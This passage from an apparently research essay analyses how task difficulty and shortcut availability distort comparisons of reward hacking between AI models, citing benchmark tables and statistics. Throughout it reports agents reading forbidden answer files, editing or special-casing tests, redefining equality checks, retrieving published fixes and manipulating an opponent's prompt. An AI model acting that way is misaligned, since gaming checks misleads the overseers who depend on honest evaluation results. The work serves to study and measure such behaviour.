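A run described by Phan and colleagues followed a similar course. Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein, and a log file revealed where a colleague's designs were stored. The model left them alone until a checker had rejected seven of its attempts. It then found the colleague's file, wrote that it shouldn't look at it, and read it in the next step. The shortcut had been available throughout, but the honest work was now going badly. A single run can't prove that the failures caused the cheating, but the experiment with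 the games suggests that they could have.

### Standard and hard versions of the same work

Thaman's main tasks belong to four families. Each has six steps, which an agent can do separately or as a chain.

| Family | The six steps |
|---|---|
| Data pipeline | Clean event logs, check them against a specification, extract features, train a model, evaluate it, test it on corrupted data |
| Log forensics | Find an unusual period in a log, extract the requests involved, match them to stored records, find the cause, write a fix, test the fix |
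| Performance optimization | Time a program, find the slow part, speed it up, handle hostile inputs, run within a memory limit, report the new timings |
| Multi-file reconstruction | Find missing records, rebuild the dataset, check its consistency, write patches, test them on new kinds of damage, report the changes |

The baseline setup for these tasks imitates common practice, in which scoring scripts and metadata sit beside the files an agent needs. Thaman did not deliberately add exploits, so the shortcuts are more realistic than those in the games but harder to list completely.

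Every step comes in a standard version and a hard version. In the standard version, an agent with the right tools can find an honest solution fairly easily. The hard version has two to ten times as much data and several other changes. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on standard tasks and 23 on hard ones.

The table gives exploit rates for all thirteen models. The success rates come from the benchmark's main results, whose exploit rates match those in the standard column.

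| Model | Task success | Exploits, standard | Exploits, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
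| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The average rate doubled, from 4.6% to 9.2%. With all the models pooled, Fisher's exact test gives a probability below 0.0001 that a difference this large would arise by chance. A sign test, which uses only whether each model's rate rose or fell, gives a probability below 0.001. All thirteen rates rose, which would happen about once in 8,000 attempts if the hard versions had no effect and each rate were equally likely to rise or fall.

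Thaman warns against applying this conclusion to single models, since the small increases from near-zero rates aren't significant individually.

The sign test also can't show why the rates rose. All thirteen models attempted the same hard versions, so if those versions had made a shortcut easier to find, every rate could have risen even if the extra work had no effect.

The increase varied too much between models for one correction to fit them all. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate rose by 8.4 percentage points, to 1.6 times its rate on standard tasks. DeepSeek-V3's rose by only 3.3 points, but that was 6.5 times its standard rate. An evaluator who had tested a model only on hard tasks therefore couldn't estimate its rate on standard tasks by subtracting another model's increase or dividing by another model's ratio.

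### Whether the shortcuts stayed the same

According to Thaman, the hard versions leave the available shortcuts unchanged. They differ from the standard versions in the amount of data, and they also have more decoy files, tighter time and memory limits, more hostile inputs, stricter rules for output format, and more hidden checks.

The decoys are the clearest problem. Thaman's policy for reducing file access treats decoys, like cached answers and parts of the test harness, as information about the evaluation that agents shouldn't be able to discover or use. If reading a decoy counts as an exploit, adding decoys gives the agent more ways to commit one. Adding them could also increase false alarms. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three borderline cases in which the agent had listed a folder but never used the metadata in it.

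Hidden checks change the kind of honest work a task requires, as well as the amount. As in the five-step chains, the agent can't tell whether its work will pass. This uncertainty may create difficulty pressure even if the task takes no longer.

Stricter output formats could instead make shortcuts harder to take, because a nearly empty report can pass a loose format check but may fail a strict one. Thaman also uses strict formats to close shortcuts in the hardened environment. The stricter formats may have kept the exploit rate on hard tasks from rising further.

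The 4.6-point average increase is therefore the effect of all the changes combined. To separate their effects, an evaluator could enlarge the data in one version, tighten the time limit in another and add decoys in a third, keeping everything else the same as in the standard version.

Hack-Verifiable TextArena largely avoids this problem because only one number changes between levels of a game. However, an agent can trigger the planted bugs by accident. In an ordinary game of Tower of Hanoi, a player who loses track and tries to put a large disk on a small one gets an error. The buggy version accepts the move, and the wrapper can count it as a hack.

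Harder games give the agent more chances to make such a mistake. Tower of Hanoi takes at least 7 moves with three disks and 127 with seven. If an agent accidentally broke the rule on 1% of its moves, about 7% of the shortest honest games with three disks would contain a "hack", compared with 72% of those with seven. The 1% is made up, but the researchers acknowledge that a less capable model may trigger a bug by accident. The published rates in this experiment combine both shortcuts, so they don't show how much of the increase came from the bugs.

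Accidents are a less convincing explanation for the increase in Wordle, because an agent with two guesses has fewer chances to enter a short word by mistake than an agent with six. An agent could still open the solution file out of curiosity, but the number of guesses has no obvious effect on that. The Wordle increase is therefore better evidence of difficulty pressure than the Tower of Hanoi increase.

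### Presence and payoff

The same shortcut can benefit an agent much more in a hard task than in an easy one. The benefit is what the agent gains over working honestly, which can be less work, a better chance of success, or both.

In Tower of Hanoi, the shortest honest solution with *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, while an agent that uses the bug needs only 2*n* − 1. It can put every disk except the largest on the spare peg, move the largest to the target, and then move the others on top of it. Moving the smaller disks to the spare peg reverses their order, and moving them again restores it.

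| Disks | Honest moves | Moves with the bug | Moves saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 31 | 9 | 22 |
| 6 | 63 | 11 | 52 |
| 7 | 127 | 13 | 114 |

A model has little reason to use the bug with three disks and a very good reason with seven, but an evaluator who recorded only whether a shortcut was present would report 100% availability at every level.

In Wordle, allowing fewer guesses reduces the number of guesses a shortcut can save but increases how much it improves the chance of winning. An agent that reads the solution file can win on its first guess at any level, which saves up to five guesses when it has six but at most one when it has two. A good player usually finds the word within six guesses but seldom within two, so reading the file improves the chance of winning much more at the hardest level. Most models hacked more when they had fewer guesses.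 The better chance of winning can explain this increase, but the number of guesses saved can't.

Matching tasks to capability can equalize how much a shortcut raises a model's chance of success without equalizing how much work it saves. Suppose a weaker model gets tasks that take a person one hour, a stronger model gets tasks that take a person eight hours, and each succeeds half the time by honest work. A shortcut that always works would raise either model's chance of success from 50% to 100%, but it would save the weaker model one hour's worth of work and the stronger model eight. If models cheat partly to save effort, the stronger model could cheat more and look less safe, even with equal honest success rates, equally many shortcuts and the same disposition to cheat.

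Thaman's results can't show which benefit of a shortcut matters more, the tool calls it saves or the better chance of success, because both probably increased on the harder tasks. In the log-file example, o3 needed only two tool calls to copy the answers. A shortcut that took two calls in both versions would save 10 calls on a typical standard task and 21 on a typical hard one. Larger data and tighter limits presumably also made honest success less likely.

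A training experiment also suggests that it matters how much work a shortcut takes relative to the task. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained a small model on mathematics problems whose prompts gave away the answer. When the prompt contained a short calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, the model took longer to learn to exploit it. All versions eventually reached almost the maximum reward, so the extra work delayed the cheating but did not prevent it.

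### Making honest work easier

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea by trying to make honest solutions easier instead of harder, which they expected more data to do. They planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and varied how much data agents received. Seven agents had to predict a target from 50 numerical features, and a hidden dataset without the shortcut showed whether a high score was genuine.

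The researchers used three tasks:

- **Shared identifiers:** Every row belongs to a source, such as a user or a device. The same sources appear in the training and test data, so an agent can look up roughly what target to expect.
- **Near-copies:** Each test row has close copies in the training data with exactly the same target, but no label that links them.
- **Random labels:** The labels are coin flips, so the best honest accuracy is 50%. An agent can only do better by fitting its predictions to the particular labels in the test.

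Across the three tasks, the reward hacking rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000, though it did not fall on the task with shared identifiers. Prasad and colleagues suggest that more data makes the honest pattern easier to learn, but that agents still take the shortcut when it remains the easiest way to get a high score.

The design of the identifier task supports this explanation. About 40% of the variation in the target comes from differences between sources that are unrelated to the features. An honest model can't predict those differences for a new source, however much data it has, but an agent can get them by looking up the source. The shortcut therefore keeps a large advantage at every size.

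The fall in the overall rate is harder to interpret, because more data could also have changed the shortcuts. Near-copies aren't labeled as such, so an agent may be less likely to notice them among 100,000 rows than among 100. When the labels are random, there is nothing to learn at any size, so easier honest work can't explain a decline. But overfitting to the test set raises accuracy less as the dataset grows. With 100 rows, the test set has only 20, and luck typically moves a model's accuracy by about 11 percentage points, so an agent that tries many models will soon find one that appears to work. With 100,000 rows, the test set has 20,000, and luck typically moves accuracy by about a third of a point.

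*BAITBENCH* therefore shows an effect in the same direction as the other two experiments, but its 23-point fall does not isolate the effect of difficulty pressure.

### When the easier tasks show more cheating

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found a case that seems to contradict this pattern. They took easy and hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench and changed one test in each so that it expected a wrong answer. The model had three attempts and saw all the test results after each one. The model counted as cheating if its program passed every test, including the wrong one. Of eight settings, the three with the highest average exploit rates included the easy problems but not the hard ones.

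This experiment differs from the others in two ways. First, no correct program could pass the incorrect test, so the chance of honest success was zero on easy and hard problems alike, and greater difficulty couldn't lower it. Second, greater difficulty could make cheating harder, because the program also had to pass all the other tests. A model that special-cased the incorrect test but failed to solve the rest of a hard problem did not count as cheating.

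Khalifa and colleagues also counted only successful hacks and found lower rates on harder problems. Attempts can therefore rise while successes fall. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) counted attempts even though the answers had been removed from the environment, and found that they were concentrated on the harder tasks. That finding is observational, since the hard and easy tasks were different pieces of work and may have differed in ways other than difficulty.

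### How the choice of tasks can reverse a ranking

Thaman's results also show what could happen if an evaluator gave hard tasks to a stronger model and standard tasks to a weaker one. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded more often than DeepSeek-V3 in the main results (88.5% versus 77.8%), so it would get the hard tasks.

| | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | **1.2%** |
| DeepSeek-V3 | **0.6%** | 3.9% |

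Opus exploited shortcuts less often than DeepSeek-V3 on every kind of task that both models did. But the evaluator would see only the two figures in bold and conclude that Opus exploits shortcuts twice as often.

The example illustrates the problem, but the counts behind it are too small to support a finding about these two models. The published confidence intervals are consistent with about 275 scored results per model on standard tasks, so DeepSeek-V3's 0.6% represents one or two exploits. If the hard tasks had a similar number of results, Opus would have about three exploits there and DeepSeek-V3 about eleven. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twenty.

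Similar reversals occur where exploits are more common. On both kinds of task, o4-mini had a lower exploit rate than DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by 5.5 percentage points on standard tasks and 7.1 on hard ones. But o4-mini's rate on hard tasks (15.2%) is higher than DeepSeek-R1-Zero's on standard tasks (13.9%). In 34 pairs of models from Thaman's table, the model with the higher success rate also had the lower exploit rate on both kinds of task. In 17 of those pairs, the order would reverse if that model were given the hard tasks and the other the standard ones. Many of these differences are small, but an evaluator who saw only one rate per model could not tell that the order had reversed.

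Comparing models on shared tasks can also mislead, because those tasks put less pressure on the stronger model. This may partly explain why hacking fell with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models on Gabor and colleagues' fixed set of problems. If Opus honestly solved about as many hard tasks as DeepSeek-V3 solved standard ones, the comparison in bold would be properly matched, and the shared tasks would make Opus look better than it would under equal pressure.

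Thaman doesn't report success rates for the hard tasks, so we can't tell whether this pairing equalizes difficulty, makes the work harder for Opus or leaves it easier. Even if success rates were equal, Opus would have faced more decoys and hidden checks than DeepSeek-V3, and a shortcut would probably have saved it more work.

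## Changing the shortcuts while leaving the difficulty alone

The opposite experiment changes the shortcuts and keeps the intended work the same, or nearly the same. Researchers have closed shortcuts, hidden them, replaced one kind with another, and altered tasks so that a model can pass only by taking a shortcut. These changes often raised or lowered a model's cheating rate several-fold, and some changed which model looked worse.

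### Closing shortcuts in the Reward Hacking Benchmark

Thaman ran the benchmark in its usual environment and in a hardened one that combined four protective measures, and also tried each measure alone:

| Environment | What changes | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | – | 6.5% |
| Randomized outputs | File names vary between runs, or intermediate files must carry a code unique to the run | 5.2% |
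| Step verification | Each step needs evidence that the agent did the work, such as a value the grader can recompute | 4.4% |
| Reduced file access | The sandbox holds only the files the task requires | 4.1% |
| Hardened boundaries | The grader rejects loosely formatted output, and the agent can't alter the harness | 3.8% |
| All four | – | 0.8% |

Each measure alone removed less than half of the exploits, but the four together removed almost nine-tenths. The four separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, which is more than the original exploit rate of 6.5%, so more than one measure must have been able to stop some of the exploits.

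The success rate was 83.2% in the usual environment and 82.8% in the hardened one, a difference that chance easily explains, so the honest work seems to have stayed about as hard. Because a run can count as both a success and an exploit, removing the exploits might have lowered the success rate. It didn't, which suggests that the agents could usually do the work honestly or that their exploits had rarely been what made a run succeed. In the log-file task, o3 found the identifiers honestly when the metadata folder was missing.

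The starting exploit rate of 6.5% doesn't match the main results for the same thirteen models, which average about 4.6%. Thaman describes the hardening figures as averages over all models and tasks but doesn't explain the difference. Including hard or chained tasks would raise the exploit rate, but it should also lower the success rate, and the 83.2% success rate is almost exactly the average in the main results. The comparison between the two environments is still sound if both used the same tasks. But the 5.7-point reduction can't be applied to the main results, because it would make the average exploit rate negative.

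Hardening hundreds of tasks by hand is slow, but weaker models can do some of the work. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, models such as GPT-5.6 Luna repaired graders so that stronger agents' attacks succeeded less often, even when those agents could read the grader's code. Agents could still complete most of the tasks legitimately. However, Thaman expects diminishing returns from hardening, because it closes the exploits that current models use and better models may find subtler ones.

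### Cursor's comparison of two harnesses

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a 2026 study by Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own model, Composer. Cursor has an interest in how models rank, but it reported that its own model had the largest drop on one of the two benchmarks.

Both benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, ask agents to fix bugs that programmers have already fixed in public projects. In the standard harness, an agent could look up the fix online or, in some cases, find it in the project's stored history. The strict harness removed that history while the agent worked and blocked internet access except to approved sites that supply software packages.

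On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. The results on SWE-bench Multilingual were similar:

| Model (reasoning setting) | Standard harness | Strict harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

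An evaluator who matched tasks to ability using the standard scores would put Opus 4.8 almost 15 points ahead of Opus 4.6. In the strict harness, its lead was 6 points. Composer and GPT-5.4 were level on the standard scores, but GPT-5.4 was 3.6 points ahead in the strict harness.

The drop in a model's score is a poor measure of how often it cheated. Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 of Opus 4.8's runs on SWE-bench Pro, and the auditor judged that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, or about 55% of all the tasks. Yet the model's score fell by only 14 points in the strict harness, so it could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without the published fix. A model that copied answers only to save effort would lose no points in the strict harness, however often it copied.

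For the same reason, Opus 4.6's stable score doesn't prove that it rarely looked up answers. Jain concludes that reward hacking is far more common in newer, more sophisticated models, but the post gives an audited retrieval rate only for Opus 4.8. GPT models generally had smaller drops and didn't show the same increase.

The strict harness may also have made honest work harder. It removed the project's earlier history, which a programmer might legitimately consult, and any documentation available only online. Opus 4.6's tiny drop suggests this mattered little, at least for that model. The drops also depend on the prompt, since models tried to hack more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

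*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a larger drop that is harder to interpret. Agents that could open saved results from earlier evaluations scored 100% on 47 contract-analysis cases, compared with 68.1% after the researchers deleted the results. But the researchers also took away all the agents' tools, so the saved results may not account for the whole 31.9-point drop.

### Hiding the same shortcut more deeply

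A shortcut can stay open and still become harder to find. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, five models played Wordle while the researchers varied only where they had put the file with the secret word:

| Level | Location of the answer file |
|---|---|
| 0 | In the agent's home folder, with the location given in the prompt |
| 1 | In the home folder among other files, so the agent has to list them |
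| 2 | One folder down |
| 3 | Two folders down, with decoys at each level |
| 4 | In a denser set of folders and decoys |
| 5 | As at level 4, but encrypted, with the key in another folder |

Each model had 30 runs at every level. Hack rates fell steadily with depth for GPT-5-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus opened the file in every run at level 0 and in none at the other levels.

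The game was equally hard at every level, and a shortcut was always available. If an evaluator tested Kimi at level 0 and Qwen at level 1, their rates of shortcut use would be 100% and 0%, even though the two models behaved identically when tested at the same level.

However, the step from level 0 to level 1 changes more than the search. The Wordle prompt doesn't forbid reading other files, and a model whose instructions say where the answer is might reasonably take this as permission to read it. The 100% rates may therefore partly reflect how models interpreted the instructions rather than a willingness to cheat.

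In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) separately tested the effects of helping agents find a cheat and of seeming to permit it. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, and their instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. Showing them a working cheat raised the number who cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Telling them that code passing the visible tests is accepted had a larger effect, raising the number from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68, even though the tests and the rule against cheating stayed the same. Two task sets can therefore contain the same shortcuts, equally easy to find, and still produce very different cheating rates because one describes more loosely what code is accepted.

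### Changing the type of shortcut

The full TextArena benchmark has 21 games and four types of shortcut. Two of the shortcuts, an answer file and a bug in the game's code, appear in single-player games. The other two appear in two-player games, where an agent can read its opponent's private instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees. In one negotiation over splitting two dollars, Gemini 3.1 Pro read that its opponent needed only 50 cents for a bus fare and decided to propose keeping $1.50.

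Each run consists of three games in a row, and the table gives the share of runs with at least one hack:

| Shortcut | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Open the answer file | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Exploit a bug in the game | 8% | 36% |
| Read the opponent's prompt | 34.3% | 0% |
| Edit the opponent's prompt | 31.4% | 0% |

Claude exploited bugs more than four times as often as Gemini but never used the opponent's prompt. The mix of shortcuts therefore determines which model looks worse. If 80% of the tasks had a bug and 20% had a leaked prompt, the expected rates would be 13% for Gemini and 29% for Claude. With the proportions reversed, they would be 29% for Gemini and 7% for Claude. The ranking changes when about 55% of the tasks have a bug.

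The difference on leaked prompts, 12 of 35 runs against none, is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference on bugs is less certain. The percentages correspond to 2 of 25 runs for Gemini and 9 of 25 for Claude, and if the two models had the same true rate, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

Difficulty pressure doesn't easily explain the reversal. In games without a hack, Claude won slightly more often than Gemini, both with bugs (67% against 62%) and with leaked prompts (46% against 39%). But the shortcut types come from different games, and some bugs were easier to find than others, so Claude might exploit fewer bugs in a different set of puzzles. An evaluator therefore can't estimate a single rate of bug exploitation here and use it to correct another benchmark's results.

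### Shortcuts in the data

In *BAITBENCH* (Prasad et al., August 2026), cheating rates varied more across task types than across models. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated most often, in 76.1% of runs, and Kimi K2.5 least often, in 20.8%. With all seven agents pooled, the rates for the three task families were 82.5% for shared identifiers, 72.5% for near-copies and 16.3% for random labels.

Kimi's low cheating rate is partly due to inactivity. It logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs, and it cheated in 46.8% of the others. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, the models' cheating rates span a narrower range, from 46.8% to 76.5%.

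The low rate for random labels depends heavily on what the judges counted. Two language models judged each run, mainly by the final program the agent submitted. They counted a run as reward hacking if the program contained an exploit, or if it did well on the public test but much worse on hidden data. They were told to record misuse of the public test during exploration as a concern, but to count it as reward hacking only if it affected the final program.

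Many agents working on random labels broke the task's rules, which let them use the test labels only through the scoring program. They read the labels directly and used them to compare models or search for a good combination. The judges could still call a run clean if the submitted program contained no trace of this and performed about as well as a coin flip on hidden data. An evaluator who counted every forbidden use of the labels would report a higher rate of misuse.

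For the other two families, the same rule can count a run as reward hacking even if the agent didn't intend to cheat, because the judging instructions include submissions that reach an inflated score through ordinary optimization. An agent that routinely gave its model every column in the data, including the source identifier, could count as a reward hacker without having noticed the problem. But in the runs that both judges called reward hacking, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut at least 88% of the time.

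The judges also disagreed most about random labels, with one finding reward hacking in 11.7% of those runs and the other in 21.0%. Leaving this family out raises the overall rate from 57.1% to 77.5%. The families also differ in the honest work they involve, since random labels contain nothing to learn, so the 66-point range doesn't isolate the effect of the shortcut. It does show that a comparison would be misleading if one model got mostly random labels and another got mostly shared identifiers.

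### Removing honest success for every model

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made it impossible for any model to succeed honestly. They altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the instructions, so any program that passed had to violate the instructions.

Each task had two versions. In the "one-off" version, one test required a wrong answer, such as 5 where the instructions implied 4. In the "conflicting" version, two tests required different answers to the same question. The prompts told agents to follow the instructions, to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, and not to modify the tests.

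On conflicting tasks made from SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of cases, Claude Opus 4.1 in 50% and o3 in 49%. Their methods differed much more than these rates. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models also wrote code that recognized a particular test, gave different answers on successive calls, or changed what "equal" meant so that every comparison succeeded.

Changing access to the tests affected the models differently. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost zero, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored those scores. Read-only access reduced cheating especially for Opus 4.1, which had relied on editing the tests, but agents could still cheat in other ways. If one task set had editable tests and the other had read-only tests, the comparison would be biased by an amount that depends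 on which model got which set.

Letting agents end a task by flagging it for a person also lowered the rate more for some models than for others. It fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but much less for Opus 4.1.

#### Why the two halves of *ImpossibleBench* aren't comparable

GPT-5 cheated in 76% of the one-off tasks made from SWE-bench but only 2.9% of those made from LiveCodeBench. Honest success was impossible in both, so differences in honest success rates can't explain the gap. But the main experiments differed in other ways:

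| | SWE-bench tasks | LiveCodeBench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original work | Fix a bug in a large software project | Write a function for a contest problem |
| Tools | Shell, Python, text editor | None |
| Maximum turns | 50 | 10 |
| Can the agent edit the tests? | Yes | No, it can only submit code |

An agent without tools can still special-case a test, but it can't edit the test file. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents tools for the LiveCodeBench tasks, most models cheated more. The prompts with and without tools also differed somewhat, so wording may explain part of the increase. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, changing the prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%.

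Making honest success impossible also doesn't make all tasks equally easy to cheat on. In the SWE-bench half of Zhong and colleagues' benchmark, models cheated more when the original task was easier, as they did in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' experiment. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to understand a complicated project even to cheat on it.

The type of altered test matters as well. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave newer Claude models the LiveCodeBench tasks with tools:

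| Model | One-off tasks | Conflicting tasks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.6% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.3% | 0% | 1.7% |

Every cheat was a special case written for the faulty test. One special case can't satisfy two tests that require different answers, so this method never worked on conflicting tasks. If evaluators gave Sonnet only conflicting tasks and Opus only one-off tasks, they would record cheating only by Opus, even though Sonnet cheated almost eight times as often on the tasks where both could cheat.

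Even when models attempt the same tasks, a benchmark built around one type of shortcut can't replace one built around another. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* compares four newer models on three benchmarks. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks from *ImpossibleBench* but on at most 2% of the tasks from *EvilGenie*. GLM-5.2 cheated the least of the four on *ImpossibleBench* but the most when the shortcut was a folder containing the solution and the tests.

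### Whether closing shortcuts hides a disposition

If evaluators close every shortcut they know of, a model that would cheat at the first opportunity may look as honest as one that never would. On this view, the fall to 0.8% in Thaman's benchmark shows that the environment was secure but is weak evidence about the models, whose weights did not change.

A low exploit rate in a hardened environment doesn't prove that an agent has good character. In Thaman's benchmark, an agent that only lists a folder while looking for answers doesn't count as exploiting anything. Removing the metadata can therefore turn an exploit into a clean run without changing what the agent was willing to do.

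An evaluator can still detect a model's disposition to take shortcuts in a hardened environment by recording failed attempts. Gui gave nine models 20 tasks from the Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM projects, with three runs per task. The agents could read files but had no internet access, and Gui had removed all later versions of the code. The agents therefore could not find the published fix, but the logs show which models searched for it.

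MiniMax M3.1 Flash looked for the answer in nine of the ten tasks from FFmpeg and LLVM. Kimi K2.7 Code's only flagged action on those tasks was a check of installed packages in a task about a build failure, which Gui regards as ordinary engineering. Claude Opus 4.8's record was equally clean on all 20 tasks. These differences can't come from some models having a shortcut that others lacked.

Attempts are harder to classify than successful exploits. Gui counts searches through system folders as serious violations because the agent might find a newer copy of the code there, but a programmer might search the same folders for a library. In a clearer case, GLM-5.3 Flash recalled that a fix existed, tried to download it, checked whether the connection had failed, searched the project for later versions, and finally worked out a fix itself. An evaluator who looked only at the final answer would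 have missed the attempts to find the existing fix.

Logged attempts also miss models that take a shortcut when they come across one but don't go looking, so the objection is right about those models. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus always opened the Wordle answer file when the prompt gave its location and never found it otherwise. If the researchers had deleted the file, neither model would have left any trace of what it did at level 0.

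Evaluators can avoid the confound by giving every task the same shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* does this for 89 command-line tasks by adding a folder with the reference solution and the tests to each, leaving the original work unchanged. A script makes the change, so evaluators could apply it to both easy and hard sets. They would still need to fix the other weaknesses in the original tasks.

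The results also depend on whether the instructions forbid the shortcut. Without any warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. When the prompt told them not to read the folder, the rates fell to 0% and 16.3%. A model's rate without a warning can't substitute for its rate with one, because the first measures how readily it uses material nobody has told it to avoid and the second measures whether it will break a clear rule.

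## Estimating the difference between models, and judging published comparisons

To estimate how much of the gap in unsafe-action rates comes from the models, an evaluator who has recorded the shortcuts in both task sets also needs some tasks that both models attempted. Without them, no statistical method can separate the effect of the model from the effect of its tasks, however many runs there are.

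### Why the effects can't be separated afterwards

A typical analysis would use logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of an unsafe action (the logarithm of the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't):

log-odds = *a* + *b* × *M* + *c* × *S*

Here *M* is 1 for the stronger model and 0 for the weaker one, and *S* is 1 for the hard set and 0 for the easy set. The coefficient *b* is meant to measure the effect of the model, and *c* the effect of the tasks. But in a capability-matched comparison, the stronger model does only hard tasks and the weaker model only easy ones, so *M* equals *S* in every run. We can therefore estimate the sum *b* + *c* from the data, but not *b* and *c* separately.

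In the running example, unsafe-action rates of 2.0% and 3.6% give a sum of 0.60. Two pairs of values with opposite implications fit the data perfectly. If *b* is 0.60 and *c* is 0, the stronger model behaves worse and the tasks have no effect. If *b* is −0.93 and *c* is 1.53, the stronger model behaves much better, but the effect of the harder tasks outweighs the improvement. Ten times as many runs would only make the estimate of the sum more precise. Statistical software often drops one of the two variables, so a coefficient labelled "model" may include the whole effect of the tasks.

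Adding the number of shortcuts in each task to the regression helps a little. The regression can adjust for that number because both sets contain tasks with and without shortcuts, but this works only if a shortcut in the hard set is as easy to find and as tempting as one in the easy set. The regression can't adjust for task length in the same way, because one set has only one-hour tasks and the other only eight-hour tasks.

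Item response theory has the same problem. Its formula depends on the difference between a model's ability and a task's difficulty, so adding the same amount to the stronger model's ability and to the difficulty of every task in that model's set doesn't change any predictions.

### The two-model example with the missing runs filled in

Suppose the evaluator now runs each model on the other model's tasks as well. The figures in bold are the ones from the original comparison:

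| | Easy set (*p* = 20%) | Hard set (*p* = 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model: use rate | **10%** | 15% |
| Weaker model: unsafe-action rate | **2.0%** | 9.0% |
| Stronger model: use rate | 4% | **6%** |
| Stronger model: unsafe-action rate | 0.8% | **3.6%** |

On each set, the stronger model's unsafe-action rate is 40% of the weaker model's, but the original comparison made it look almost twice the weaker model's.

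The evaluator can now split the 1.6-point gap by going from the weaker model on the easy set to the stronger model on the easy set, and from there to the stronger model on the hard set:

| Change | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stronger model instead of weaker, both on the easy set | −1.2 |
| More tasks with an open shortcut (0.4 × average use rate of 5%) | +2.0 |
| Higher use rate on hard tasks (2 points × average availability of 40%) | +0.8 |
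| Total | +1.6 |

The 0.8 points measure difficulty pressure alone only if the shortcuts in the two sets are equally easy to find and use. Otherwise, they also include the effect of one set having easier shortcuts.

Changing the set first and the model second would give +7.0 points for the set and −5.4 for the model. The signs are the same in either order, but the sizes differ because the hard set gives any difference between the models more chances to show. An evaluator should publish all four rates so that readers can calculate the effects in either order.

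The earlier split, made without the extra runs, attributed −1.6 points to use rates. That figure is the sum of −2.4 points from the model and +0.8 from difficulty, both calculated at the average availability of the two sets.

These results show which model behaves better on identical tasks. Comparing the models' dispositions takes a further step, because every task is easier for the stronger model. Suppose that each model honestly succeeds on half of its own set, including half of the tasks with a shortcut. At that level of difficulty, the weaker model uses shortcuts at a rate of 10% and the stronger model at 6%. This gap of four points is smaller than the gap on either common set, which is six points on the easy set and nine on the hard one. Some of the stronger model's advantage on common tasks would therefore come from its skill. To measure how much, the evaluator needs tasks at several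 levels of difficulty, with the same shortcuts at each level.

### Common questions in educational testing

Testing companies have faced this problem for decades, because students who sit an exam in different years answer different questions. Kolen (1988), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology*, imagines that the average score on a 40-question test rises from 27 one year to 30 the next. The scores alone can't show whether the second group knew more, its test was easier, or both.

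One solution is to put some of the same questions in both tests. In Kolen's example, two groups take different 100-question tests that share 20 questions:

| | Average score on own test | Correct on the shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 72 | 65% |
| Group B | 77 | 75% |

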